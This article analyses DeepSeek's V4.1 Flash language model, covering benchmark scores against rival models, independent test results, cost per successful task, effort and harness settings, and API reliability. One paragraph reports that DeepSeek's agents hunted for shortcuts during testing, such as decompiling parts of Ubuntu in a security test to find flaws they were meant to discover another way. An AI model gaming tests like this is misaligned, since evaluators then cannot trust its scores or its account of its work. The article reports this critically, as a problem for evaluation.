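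DeepSeek says it used no new algorithms after finishing the base model, and that better data and environments "account for essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage. Its charts show scores on coding tests rising as reinforcement learning continued. But DeepSeek kept the algorithm fixed, so it can't tell how much a better one would have added. The claim also doesn't cover the base model, which is larger than V4 Flash's and accounts for some of the difference between the two finished models.

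### The base model knows less than V4 Pro's

DeepSeek compared the three base models on 16 text tests, and V4 Pro's base model scored higher than V4.1 Flash's on 12 of them. Many of the differences are around a point, so DeepSeek's description of the two as "fully on par" is fair for many of the tests, but not for those of factual recall or long documents.

| Test | What it asks for | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
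|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short facts from memory | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| MultiLoKo | Local knowledge in 31 languages | 42.6 | 50.9 | 45.5 |
| LongBench-V2 | Answers about long texts | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | School maths in several languages | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
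| HumanEval | Short programs | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |

On SimpleQA Verified, V4.1 Flash scores about halfway between the other two models. This is roughly what you would expect from their sizes, since a model has to store facts in its parameters and V4 Pro's backbone has almost three times as many. V4.1 Flash can also use Engram's tables, but they evidently don't close the gap.

V4.1 Flash has the best score of the three on GSM8K, a test of school maths in English (93.0), but, oddly, the worst on MGSM, which asks similar questions in other languages. DeepSeek's removal of machine translations may have given the model less practice in those languages. But one test is weak evidence for this, and V4.1 Flash did better than V4 Flash on MultiLoKo.

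DeepSeek also measured how well the base models predict text from its internal documents, private code and academic material. V4.1 Flash did best on every set, by 5 to 10 per cent. Private text is much less likely than public test questions to leak into training data, so this is useful evidence that the model improved at DeepSeek's kind of work, though nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

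Customers who used V4 Pro to answer factual questions without a search tool, or to analyse very long documents, may therefore have got worse results after DeepSeek began sending V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash.

### How the finished model compares

The next table shows some of DeepSeek's results for the September version, in per cent. DeepSeek set all the models to their maximum reasoning effort. It ran V4.1 Flash's coding tests without internet access.

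| Test | V4.1 Flash | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | V4 Pro | V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1: software engineering tasks | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 54.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: practical tasks on a command line | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: harder tasks, many of them scientific | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench: a whole code project from a description | 65.4 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 54.2 |
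| ProgramBench: rebuilding an existing program from scratch | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 15.5 | – |
| AutomationBench: office workflows | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 37.7 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science, multiple choice | 90.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many fields | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 42.7* | 37.8* |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.9 | 63.6 | – | 59.8 | 60.0 | 51.5 |
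| Chartography: reading professional charts, with tools | 78.9 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 68.1 | – | – |

The starred scores leave out questions that include images. On the text questions alone, V4.1 Flash scored 39.1, slightly better than V4 Flash but worse than V4 Pro.

V4.1 Flash is a clear improvement on DeepSeek's earlier models. In its full results, it beats V4 Pro on 14 of the 16 tests that both models took. The two exceptions are GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which both depend heavily on knowledge. V4.1 Flash also beats Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on 13 of 16 tests and ties on one.

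The comparison with closed models is more mixed. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash can "match closed-source frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks". Of DeepSeek's 19 tests, 17 have a score for Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or both. V4.1 Flash beats the better of these scores on 6 and falls short on 11. Four of the 11 gaps are about five points or less. Even if those count as matches, V4.1 Flash matches or beats the closed models on 10 of the 17 tests. The other seven gaps are all about 10 points or more.

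Some of the wins are also too small to mean much. On DeepSWE, V4.1 Flash leads Opus 5 by 0.2 points, but its score fell to 65.5 when DeepSeek ran it in a different harness. The four-point lead on AutomationBench is more convincing. So is the three-point lead on Agents' Last Exam, another test of general agent work, where V4.1 Flash scored 31.8 and Opus 5 scored 28.6.

DeepSeek also says the model can complete "over 95% of real-world tasks", but none of the tests in its table measures that. The model's score of 54.8 on AutomationBench doesn't support the claim, though it doesn't disprove it either, because test designers choose difficult tasks on purpose.

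### Why the gap widens on harder tests

The scores of V4.1 Flash, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and V4 Pro span only 2.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 39 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The older test has become too easy to distinguish between them. Kimi K3 comes within a point of Opus 5 on version 2.1 but scores less than a quarter as much on version 4.0.

V4.1 Flash's tie with the closed models on the easier test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on harder work. On version 4.0, it scores two and a half times as high as V4 Pro or Kimi K3, but 20.6 points lower than Opus 5. It also trails GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 37.9.

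GPQA Diamond has the same problem as Terminal-Bench 2.1. V4.1 Flash scores 2.5 points below Opus 5, a difference of about five of the test's 198 questions. Humanity's Last Exam shows the difference in expert knowledge much better, with a gap of 19.5 points.

That gap disappears when the models can use tools, which raise Opus 5's score by 7 points and V4.1 Flash's by 27. V4.1 Flash seems to reason well enough to answer many of these questions once it can look things up or run calculations. Its maths results also suggest that it reasons well. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems that require little outside knowledge, it scored 65.6, the same as Kimi K3 and slightly more than V4 Pro.

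Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because agents in Terminal-Bench 4.0 also have tools. V4.1 Flash may also have had too little suitable practice. DeepSeek's task-building agents start from public code and from the daily work of its employees and partners, which should produce plenty of ordinary programming and office tasks but few that require years of scientific training. Answers to such specialized tasks are also harder to check automatically.

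The model struggles with large programming tasks as well as with science. On ProgramBench, an attempt counts only if the rebuilt program passes nearly all of the hidden tests, and V4.1 Flash managed this about half as often as Opus 5. It also trailed Opus 5 by 10 points on NL2Repo-Bench. It can handle most single changes to an existing project but is less reliable at building a whole one.

V4.1 Flash is better than Kimi K3 on images and slightly behind the closed models. It trails both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Chartography and on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. It scored 89.6 on BabyVision, which tests basic visual perception, between GPT-5.6 Sol (88.9) and Opus 5 (94.1).

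### The models missing from the table

DeepSeek's table leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although its report names both as top-tier models. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash "closely approaches" them and feels similar in daily use, but admits that they are better at the hardest tasks. It also warns that similar test scores don't mean the models are equally capable, because many standard tests have become too easy.

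DeepSeek gives no scores for GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how far V4.1 Flash trails it. Opus 5 leads V4.1 Flash by about 20 points on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a stronger model would presumably lead by more.

### Do independent tests agree?

The day after the release, The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* said it was not yet clear whether independent testing would confirm DeepSeek's scores. Franzen wrote that early results from outside the company suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

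The results from Vals AI support that view. On its main index, which combines several tests, V4.1 Flash scored 57.86 per cent, behind 14 closed-weight models. It ranked first among open-weight models, effectively tied with Kimi K3 at 57.81. In DeepSeek's own tests, by contrast, V4.1 Flash beats Kimi K3 nearly everywhere and competes with the best closed models in the table.

V4.1 Flash did better on some of Vals AI's individual tests. It came first of 34 models on SkillsBench, which measures how well agents use written instructions for particular kinds of work. It scored 69.8 per cent with the instructions and 61.7 per cent without them. On a test of moving code to a new language or framework, it came ninth of 58 with 45.6 per cent, just ahead of GLM-5.3. On Vibe Code Bench, which asks for complete applications, it scored 84.7, which was 0.2 points below Kimi K3.

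Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only test that both DeepSeek and Vals AI ran. DeepSeek reported a score of 90.6 per cent. Vals AI measured 74.5 per cent over three full runs, and another open-weight model scored higher.

The harness or reasoning effort could explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model scored at least 84 in every harness at maximum effort, and 82.4 in DeepSeek's harness at a quarter of that effort. A weaker harness combined with low effort might bring the score close to Vals AI's figure. Stricter time limits or a slow connection to the model could also have lowered the result. A customer who doesn't copy DeepSeek's setup shouldn't expect to get 90.6.

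DeepSeek may also have unintentionally fitted the model to the tests. Throughout reinforcement learning, it tracked scores on DeepSWE and other public coding tests and merged versions of the model from several training runs. If it chose between versions partly by these scores, the final scores would make the model look somewhat better at new tasks than it is.

Agents may also cheat on tests. DeepSeek removed project histories and leftover files where an agent might find the answer, but still saw its agents looking for shortcuts. In one security test, for example, they decompiled parts of the Ubuntu operating system to find flaws they were supposed to discover by other means. DeepSeek asks other researchers to prioritise detecting such behaviour. Cheating affects tests of any capable agent, so it doesn't necessarily favour V4.1 Flash over its competitors.

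In an academic test from November, *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) examined whether agents handle unfamiliar tools better when they can see in advance what the tools return. With this help, V4.1 Flash went from solving 27 of 49 agent tasks in ACEBench to 31, and from 53 of 78 conversations in ToolTalk to 56. Some of its failures seem to come from wrong guesses about how a tool behaves, which better documentation could prevent. But the samples are small, and three or four extra successes could be partly luck.

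### Where DeepSeek started from in the summer

Before September, DeepSeek's V4 models trailed the leading models in independent testing. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4-Flash-0731 50 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. This was 10 points more than the April version of V4 Flash and 6 more than V4 Pro at the time. V4 Pro reached 53 after its own update in August. According to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, that was third among open-weight models and about 10 points below the best closed ones. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported a score of 57 for Kimi K3.

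V4.1 Flash's tie with Kimi K3 on Vals AI's index therefore suggests that DeepSeek caught up with its strongest open-weight competitor in about a month. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different tests. Vals AI measured a 4.3-point improvement over V4-Flash-0731, with the largest gain in legal research. DeepSeek's table shows much larger gains over V4 Flash, with 20 points on DeepSWE and 17 on AutomationBench.

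These summer scores can't be compared with newer ones from Artificial Analysis. Its page *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420* now gives the April model 24 points instead of 40, apparently because the index has a new scale.

Arena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. On its web development list, V4-Flash-0731 came seventh with 1,577 points, and the updated V4 Pro came 10th of 115 later in August. DeepSeek's smaller model was already competing with its larger one in coding before V4.1 Flash replaced both.

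### Several agents working together

DeepSeek also trained V4.1 Flash to work in a team. A lead agent divides a job and creates teammates, which all edit the same copy of the code and message each other. During reinforcement learning, the team earned a reward for solving the task and a bonus for sharing the work, and lost points for steps that made others wait.

DeepSeek tested this on 172 ProgramBench tasks and gave each attempt a fixed amount of time. After one hour, the team and a single agent did about equally well, succeeding in 13.6 and 12.8 per cent of attempts. After eight hours, the team succeeded in 30.0 per cent and the single agent in 20.4. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of larger software projects, the team scored 32.9 per cent after 20 hours and the single agent 28.2.

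These results are preliminary. DeepSeek compared the best team setup it had found with the best single agent, which may favour the team if DeepSeek tried more team setups than single agents. The comparison also limited time rather than tokens. Several agents can use many more tokens in eight hours than one can, so the results don't show that a team does better than a single agent with the same number of tokens. Even with a team, V4.1 Flash scored below Opus 5's 37.0 per cent on ProgramBench, although that score is for the full set of tasks.

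### What Flash-1017 changed

Flash-1017 differs from the September version only in its weights, so any change in ability comes from further training. DeepSeek says it trained the model to build complete projects better, using "reinforcement learning with self-feedback". This presumably means that the model judges its own work. The examples in the announcement include a browser-based racing game and a 3D model of the Forbidden City.

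vLLM's guide quotes two of DeepSeek's scores for the new version:

| Test | September version | Flash-1017 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8 | 42.6 | 56.3 | 44.5 |

The September version was weak on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Flash-1017 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 and trails Opus 5 by 9.5 points, less than half the earlier gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, it is now about level with Kimi K3 but still 13.7 points behind Opus 5.

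The second result is surprising if the model was limited mainly by how many facts its parameters can store, because the number of parameters didn't change. Part of the September deficit must have come from how the model used what it knew, or from gaps that more training could fill. The rest of the deficit may be harder to remove without a larger model.

DeepSeek also reports that Flash-1017 finishes tasks faster and writes shorter answers. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) lists visual understanding among the improvements. DeepSeek measured all of these gains itself, and Vals AI's September ranking is for the original version. The 16-point disagreement over Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a reason to wait for outside results before relying on the new scores.

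### Among the models of December 2026

V4.1 Flash's competitors have also improved. The strongest public models are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, two of which succeed models that DeepSeek already considered better than V4.1 Flash in September. Flash-1017 still trails Opus 5 on the two difficult tests above, so it is very likely further behind the current leaders on that kind of work. The gap is probably much smaller for routine coding and office tasks, where even the September version matched Opus 5.

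Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is now the strongest open-weight model. The September version of V4.1 Flash only tied with K3.1 Pro's predecessor on Vals AI's index, and both companies have improved their models since then. Flash-1017 is therefore probably one of the better open-weight models, but no longer the best.

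## What does a finished task cost?

Running V4.1 Flash on a task usually costs less than a dollar, so the full cost depends mostly on how often it succeeds and how long people spend checking its work. On ordinary coding tasks, it is cheaper than Claude Opus 5 no matter how much checking costs. In the example below, Opus 5 becomes cheaper on very hard tasks once checking an attempt costs more than about $20.

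Price per token is a poor guide to what a task costs because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. SemiAnalysis calls cost per task the "true north star metric" for model pricing. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* puts the two models within a point of each other on its Intelligence Index. Grok 4.5 costs 5 times DeepSeek's peak rate for output tokens, nearly 7 times for new input tokens and 50 times for cached tokens. But V4.1 Flash wrote 89,000 tokens per task and Grok 4.5 only 27,000, so a task cost $1.04 on Grok 4.5 and $0.27 on V4.1 Flash, a difference of about four times.

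Cost per task still leaves out failures. A failed attempt also uses tokens, and someone has to find out that it failed, which takes longer when the model often guesses. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. V4.1 Flash scored −5, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones, while Grok 4.5 scored 25.

### Cost per success

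The expected cost of one success is

(*m* + *c*) / *p*

where *m* is the model's cost per attempt, *c* is the cost of checking an attempt and *p* is the success rate. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of four, a company pays for four attempts per success on average and has to check all four.

The 100-call session, counted here as one attempt, costs $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $13.50 on Opus 5. These figures use illustrative token counts and assume that both models use the same number of tokens. DeepSeek reports success rates on Terminal-Bench 4.0 of 31.2 per cent for V4.1 Flash and 51.8 per cent for Opus 5. On DeepSWE, the rates are 74.2 per cent for V4.1 Flash and 74.0 per cent for Opus 5. The table shows the cost per success.

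| Checking cost per attempt | Terminal-Bench 4.0: V4.1 Flash | Terminal-Bench 4.0: Opus 5 | DeepSWE: V4.1 Flash | DeepSWE: Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.48 | $26 | $0.20 | $18 |
| $5 | $17 | $36 | $7 | $25 |
| $20 | $65 | $65 | $27 | $45 |
| $50 | $161 | $123 | $68 | $86 |
| $100 | $321 | $219 | $135 | $153 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two models cost the same per success when

(0.15 + *c*) / 0.312 = (13.50 + *c*) / 0.518

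which gives *c* = $20.07. That pays for 20 minutes of work at $60 an hour. An expert could easily need longer to check a scientific task, and Opus 5 would then be cheaper even though its fee is 90 times as high. On DeepSWE, V4.1 Flash has a lower fee and a success rate at least as high, so it is cheaper at any checking cost.

The formula assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, that the checker always recognises a failure, and that a failure does no further damage. The example also assumes that checking costs the same for both models.

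Repeated attempts probably help less than the formula implies, because some tasks are hard for every model. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, looked at DeepSWE results when V4-Flash-0731 tries each task first and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tries the ones it fails. V4 Flash alone solved 53.3 per cent of tasks, and Luna alone solved 67.2 per cent. The pair solved 78.9 per cent, less than the 84.7 per cent expected if their failures were unrelated. A second attempt by the same model would probably add even less than switching to Luna.

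At $0.385 per task, the pair still cost 37 per cent less than Luna alone, and it solved more tasks. These gains depend on having tests that detect failures automatically, which DeepSWE has.

If a company tries each task only once and has a person do the ones that fail, the cost per task is

*m* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

where *h* is what the person's work costs. The checking cost is now the same on both sides. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 costs $13.35 more per attempt but leaves 20.6 fewer tasks in every 100 for people to do. It is therefore cheaper when a person's work on a failed task costs more than about $65.

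### How DeepSeek trained the effort setting

Users can also change how much V4.1 Flash reasons with an effort setting from 1 to 100, which is written into the model's instructions. DeepSeek's API offers three presets: low (50), high (75) and max (100).

DeepSeek taught the model to follow this setting during reinforcement learning. As *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains, the model wrote several answers to each problem at each of a few effort levels. Training compared each answer only with others at the same level, so short answers at low effort did not compete with long ones at high effort. Each answer also lost some of its reward for length:

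penalty = the smaller of *C*(max) and *k*(*b*) × *ℓ* / *L*

*k*(*b*) = *k*(0) × exp(−(*b* − *b*(min)) / *τ*)

Here *ℓ* is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* is a reference length, *b* is the effort level and *C*(max) is the largest possible penalty. The penalty per token, *k*(*b*), is highest at the lowest effort level, *b*(min), and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the effort rises by *τ*.

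Suppose that at the lowest level, reasoning for one more reference length costs 0.4 points of reward, and a correct answer earns one point. The extra reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. At an effort level *τ* higher, 15 points are enough. (The 0.4 is an invented figure.)

DeepSeek chose an exponential formula because extra reasoning usually has diminishing returns. If the benefit of each further token also shrinks exponentially, the best length is

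*ℓ* = constant + (*s* / *τ*) × *b*

where *s* measures how slowly the benefit shrinks. Equal steps in effort then add equal amounts of reasoning. This also helps explain why the model can handle effort levels between the ones it trained on. DeepSeek presents the derivation as an approximation and doesn't expect measured lengths to follow it exactly.

### What more effort buys

Raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifts the DeepSWE score from 66.0 to 74.2 per cent and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 82.4 to 90.6, but produces roughly 2.5 times as much output. Settings from 60 to 80 give most of the gain. DeepSeek says they use less than half the tokens of the maximum setting, but also that the final step to 100 makes agent sessions 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. The second claim means that the setting just before 100 uses 56 to 63 per cent of the maximum, so "less than half" probably applies only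 to the lower part of the range.

The gain depends heavily on the task. On MathArena Apex, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 25.3 to 65.6 per cent as the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose by only 1.3 points.

DeepSeek recommends moderate effort for everyday agent work and maximum effort for the most difficult tasks. This advice makes sense if software checks the results or speed matters. If a person checks them, maximum effort can be cheaper because that person has fewer failures to review.

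For example, suppose each DeepSWE attempt costs $0.06 at effort 25 and $0.15 at effort 100, the maximum. Maximum effort then has a lower cost per success than effort 25 if checking an attempt costs more than $0.66, or 40 seconds at $60 an hour. Now suppose the last increase in effort, to 100, raised the cost per attempt from $0.09 to $0.15 but the success rate only from 73.2 to 74.2 per cent. That increase would lower the cost per success if checking an attempt cost more than about $4.30, or a little over four minutes.

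More effort doesn't always raise the score in agent work. DeepSeek tested the effort setting in three harnesses, and in most cases the score levelled off or dipped between 25 and 100, even though output kept growing. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, showed the smallest change on DeepSWE. The best setting in one harness may therefore be a poor choice in another.

### The harness matters as much as the effort

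DeepSeek ran the same model on the same DeepSWE tasks at maximum effort, changing only the harness, which is the software around them. The scores ranged from 65.5 to 74.2 per cent.

| Harness | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE: a single command-line tool | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal: a single command-line tool | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard: 26 tools | 70.5 | 85.8 |
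| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC: the model writes programs that call the tools | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi, an open-source coding harness | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex, from OpenAI | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The 8.7-point difference on DeepSWE is slightly larger than the gain from raising the effort from 25 to 100. V4.1 Flash does as well in mini-SWE at effort 25 as in OpenCode at effort 100. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because DeepSeek ran each DeepSWE task eight times, and four versions of Claude Code scored within 1.4 points of each other.

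The two harnesses with only one tool did best on both tests. Their simplicity may help, but DeepSeek also used the Minimal mode heavily in training. DeepSeek trained the model in OpenCode and Pi too, so lack of training in a harness can't fully explain the scores at the bottom of the table.

DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities "transfer well" between harnesses. This is fair in that the model works in all of them, but its scores vary enough to affect costs. At its OpenCode score of 65.5 per cent, V4.1 Flash is no longer cheaper than Opus 5 (74.0 per cent) at every checking cost. Opus 5 becomes cheaper when checking costs about $103 per attempt, assuming its own score stays the same.

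### Independent measurements of cost and speed

Artificial Analysis measures what models cost on the tasks in its Intelligence Index. The table combines its launch figures for V4.1 Flash with figures from its *Claude Opus 5 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*, which uses the same version of the index. The times cover only token generation.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Time per task |
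|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, max | 40 | $0.27 | 89,000 | 414 s |
| V4 Pro (April), max | 31 | $0.12 | 49,000 | 388 s |
| Grok 4.5, high | 39 | $1.04 | 27,000 | 505 s |
| Opus 5, low | 40 | $1.10 | 15,000 | 189 s |
| Opus 5, medium | 45 | $2.19 | 29,000 | 373 s |
| Opus 5, max | 51 | $5.86 | 73,000 | 898 s |

At maximum effort, Opus 5 costs 22 times as much per task as V4.1 Flash and scores 11 points higher. At low effort, it gets the same score as V4.1 Flash for only four times the cost. It generates 46 tokens per second, compared with 194 for V4.1 Flash, but takes less than half as long because it needs only a sixth as many tokens.

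The $0.27 figure is based on DeepSeek's peak rates, so a task costs about $0.14 off-peak. That is close to what a task cost on V4 Pro at its discounted spring price, and V4.1 Flash scores nine points higher.

Vals AI tested V4.1 Flash at high effort instead of maximum. A test on Vals AI's main index cost $0.303 at peak rates and took 25 minutes and 34 seconds on average. Kimi K3, with almost the same score, cost $6.47 and took more than twice as long. On Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether models can build complete applications, V4.1 Flash cost $0.41 per task and Kimi K3 cost $17.59. On Code Migration, GLM-5.3 cost $24.91 per test, while V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher for less than $1.

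Vals AI also found that V4.1 Flash cost less per test than V4-Flash-0731 on most agent benchmarks. Its list prices per token are two to four times as high, but it used far fewer tokens.

A later update of Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* still gives a cost of $0.27 per task, but with a higher speed of 209 tokens per second and a shorter time of 312 seconds per task. Speeds vary much more among other hosts. In December, OpenRouter listed standard speeds from 17 to 270 tokens per second, at which writing 89,000 tokens would take between 5.5 and 87 minutes.

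OpenRouter's data also suggest that the $0.15 figure for the session is optimistic. In that session, 99 per cent of the input comes from the cache. On OpenRouter, the share ranged from 75 to 94 per cent across hosts, and was 92.6 per cent at the host with the most traffic. With 92.6 per cent of the input cached, the same session would cost $0.34 at DeepSeek's off-peak rates.

Yotta Labs quotes DeepSeek's own DeepSWE score of 77.0 for Flash-1017. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI list their costs per task under the September release. Because the architecture and prices are unchanged, Flash-1017's speed and cost per token should be about the same, and a task should cost less if the outputs really are shorter.

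The comparison with Opus 5 depends heavily on which success rate is used. Both independent testers gave the September version a lower score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than DeepSeek reported. The next table shows the checking cost above which Opus 5 becomes cheaper, first with the example's model costs ($0.15 and $13.50) and then with those measured by Artificial Analysis ($0.27 and $5.86).

| V4.1 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Example costs | Measured costs |
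|---|---|---|
| 19.7 (Vals AI) | $8 | $3 |
| 26.8 (Artificial Analysis) | $14 | $6 |
| 31.2 (DeepSeek) | $20 | $8 |
| 42.3 (Flash-1017, DeepSeek) | $59 | $25 |

All rows use the score of 51.8 that DeepSeek reported for Opus 5. If Opus 5 also did worse in the independent tests, the figures in the first two rows would be higher. The measured costs are averages across the whole index, and tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 may cost more.

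### How a company can test the model on its own tasks

Because results vary so much by task and harness, a company can learn more from a small test of its own than from any of these figures. DataNorth AI's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* recommends testing the model on the company's own code and harness, and measuring cost per completed task first. One way to do this is:

1. **Choose about 60 finished tasks** from the company's records, with easy and hard ones in their usual proportions. Write down what counts as success for each before running any model, and remove the old solutions from the files the agent can see.
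2. **Fix the setup.** Use the harness that employees will use, and note the model version, host and time limit. Set the effort as a number where possible, and try at least 50, 75 and 100.
3. **Run every task four times with each model.** The DeepSWE leaderboard does this, according to Epoch AI. It counts timeouts and full contexts as failures, but excludes errors caused by the host.
4. **Have people check the results without knowing which model produced them.** Record the minutes they spend on failures as well as successes, and any damage, such as code that used to work and no longer does.
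5. **Record the bill and the time taken**, with separate counts of cached input, new input and output.
6. **Divide the total cost by the number of successes.** Suppose V4.1 Flash succeeds in 130 of 240 attempts. At $0.15 each, the attempts cost $36. If checking takes 15 minutes per attempt at $60 an hour, it costs $3,600. Each success then costs $28, of which the model accounts for 28 cents.
7. **Allow for chance.** With 60 tasks and a success rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is between 6 and 13 percentage points, depending on how often repeated runs of a task agree. Comparing the models task by task gives a clearer result than comparing their averages.
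8. **Calculate the cost of using two models together.** The same records show how many of V4.1 Flash's failures the more expensive model solved, and so whether it pays to try V4.1 Flash first.

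## How can a company use the model, and what breaks when versions change?

A company can send its requests to DeepSeek or to another firm that hosts the weights, or it can run the weights itself. DeepSeek's service takes the least work and is usually the cheapest, but DeepSeek can replace the model behind a name at any time, as it did in October. A company that runs the weights itself decides when the version changes. But it also has to pay for chips while they sit idle, and at rental prices, running the weights costs less than using DeepSeek's service only at very high volumes.

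| | DeepSeek | Another host | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the version | DeepSeek | The host, sometimes the customer | The company |
| Discount on cached input | 98 per cent | 80 per cent at DeepInfra | No charge per token |
| Web search and file reading | Part of the API | Varies | The company adds its own |
| Main cost | Tokens | Tokens | Chips, busy or idle, and staff |

### Connecting to DeepSeek's service

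A program tells the API which model it wants by sending a name with each request. For V4.1 Flash the name is `deepseek-flash`.

The API accepts requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses formats and in Anthropic's Messages format. Each format sets where a request puts the instructions, the conversation and the list of tools, and how the answer comes back. A program written for either company's models therefore needs little more than a new address, key and model name to use DeepSeek's. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), V4 supported Chat Completions and Messages from its launch in April. DeepSeek added Responses to V4 Flash in July and to V4 Pro in August, along with a script that sets up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

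V4.1 Flash also accepts images in ordinary requests. With the open weights, each image uses at most 1,024 tokens, according to vLLM. If DeepSeek bills images by the same count, a dollar covers about 6,500 images at off-peak rates.

On 13 November, DeepSeek added more of its chat app's features to the API, which can now read PDF and Office files, follow links and search the web. DeepSeek's servers handle the intermediate steps. These features are not part of the model's weights, so a company that relies on them will have to replace them if it stops using DeepSeek's API.

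Besides the context length, DataNorth AI lists limits of 384,000 output tokens and 2,500 simultaneous requests. The request limit is generous, since it would allow 500 calls per second, or about 43 million a day, if each call took five seconds.

### Outages and scarce chips

Reliability is a bigger concern than the formal limits. 第一财经 counted at least five partial outages or other faults on DeepSeek's status page between the start of October and mid-November, affecting the chat service and the APIs for both V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash. The worst, on 15 October, lasted five hours. If the API was down for all five hours, its availability in October was at most 99.3 per cent.

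Demand has grown quickly. On OpenRouter, use of the model rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of 14 September to 59.2 trillion in the week of 9 November, more than any other model. That total includes other companies' servers, but DeepSeek's own are evidently short of capacity too. In November it began limiting free users of its app and website, as Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reported. Some ran out of their daily quota in less than two hours, and others could not continue conversations that had been inactive for seven days, or in some cases for 72 hours. (DeepSeek guarantees stored state for 72 hours, so continuing an older chat may mean processing all of it again.)

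The API has separate limits, which did not change. But paying customers and free users probably compete for some of the same chips, and DeepSeek will need time to add more using money from its reported second funding round.

A company can protect itself by keeping an account with a second host that runs the same weights. The second host won't have the customer's text in its cache, so it would have to process that text again after a switch. For an agent with a 200,000-token record, this would cost about six cents at DeepInfra's standard rate.

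### The plan to retire V4 Pro

DeepSeek changed its plan for V4 Pro twice in three days. On 9 September it announced that V4.1 Flash would answer all V4 Pro requests, at Flash prices, until V4.1 Pro was ready. On 10 September, the day of the release, it postponed the switch to noon Beijing time on 14 September, and on 11 September it cancelled it. The dates come from ITHome's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026).

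In an email to API users, DeepSeek said that internal and external tests had shown V4.1 Flash to be better than V4 Pro on "all key metrics, including performance, cost, speed, and task completion time". *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026) includes the full email. In yuan, V4 Pro costs 7.5 times as much as V4.1 Flash for cached input, 4.5 times for new input and 3.4 times for output.

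DeepSeek likely also wanted to retire V4 Pro to free a lot of chip time, though the email doesn't mention this. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for every token, three times as many as V4.1 Flash uses for output and six times as many as V4.1 Flash uses for input.

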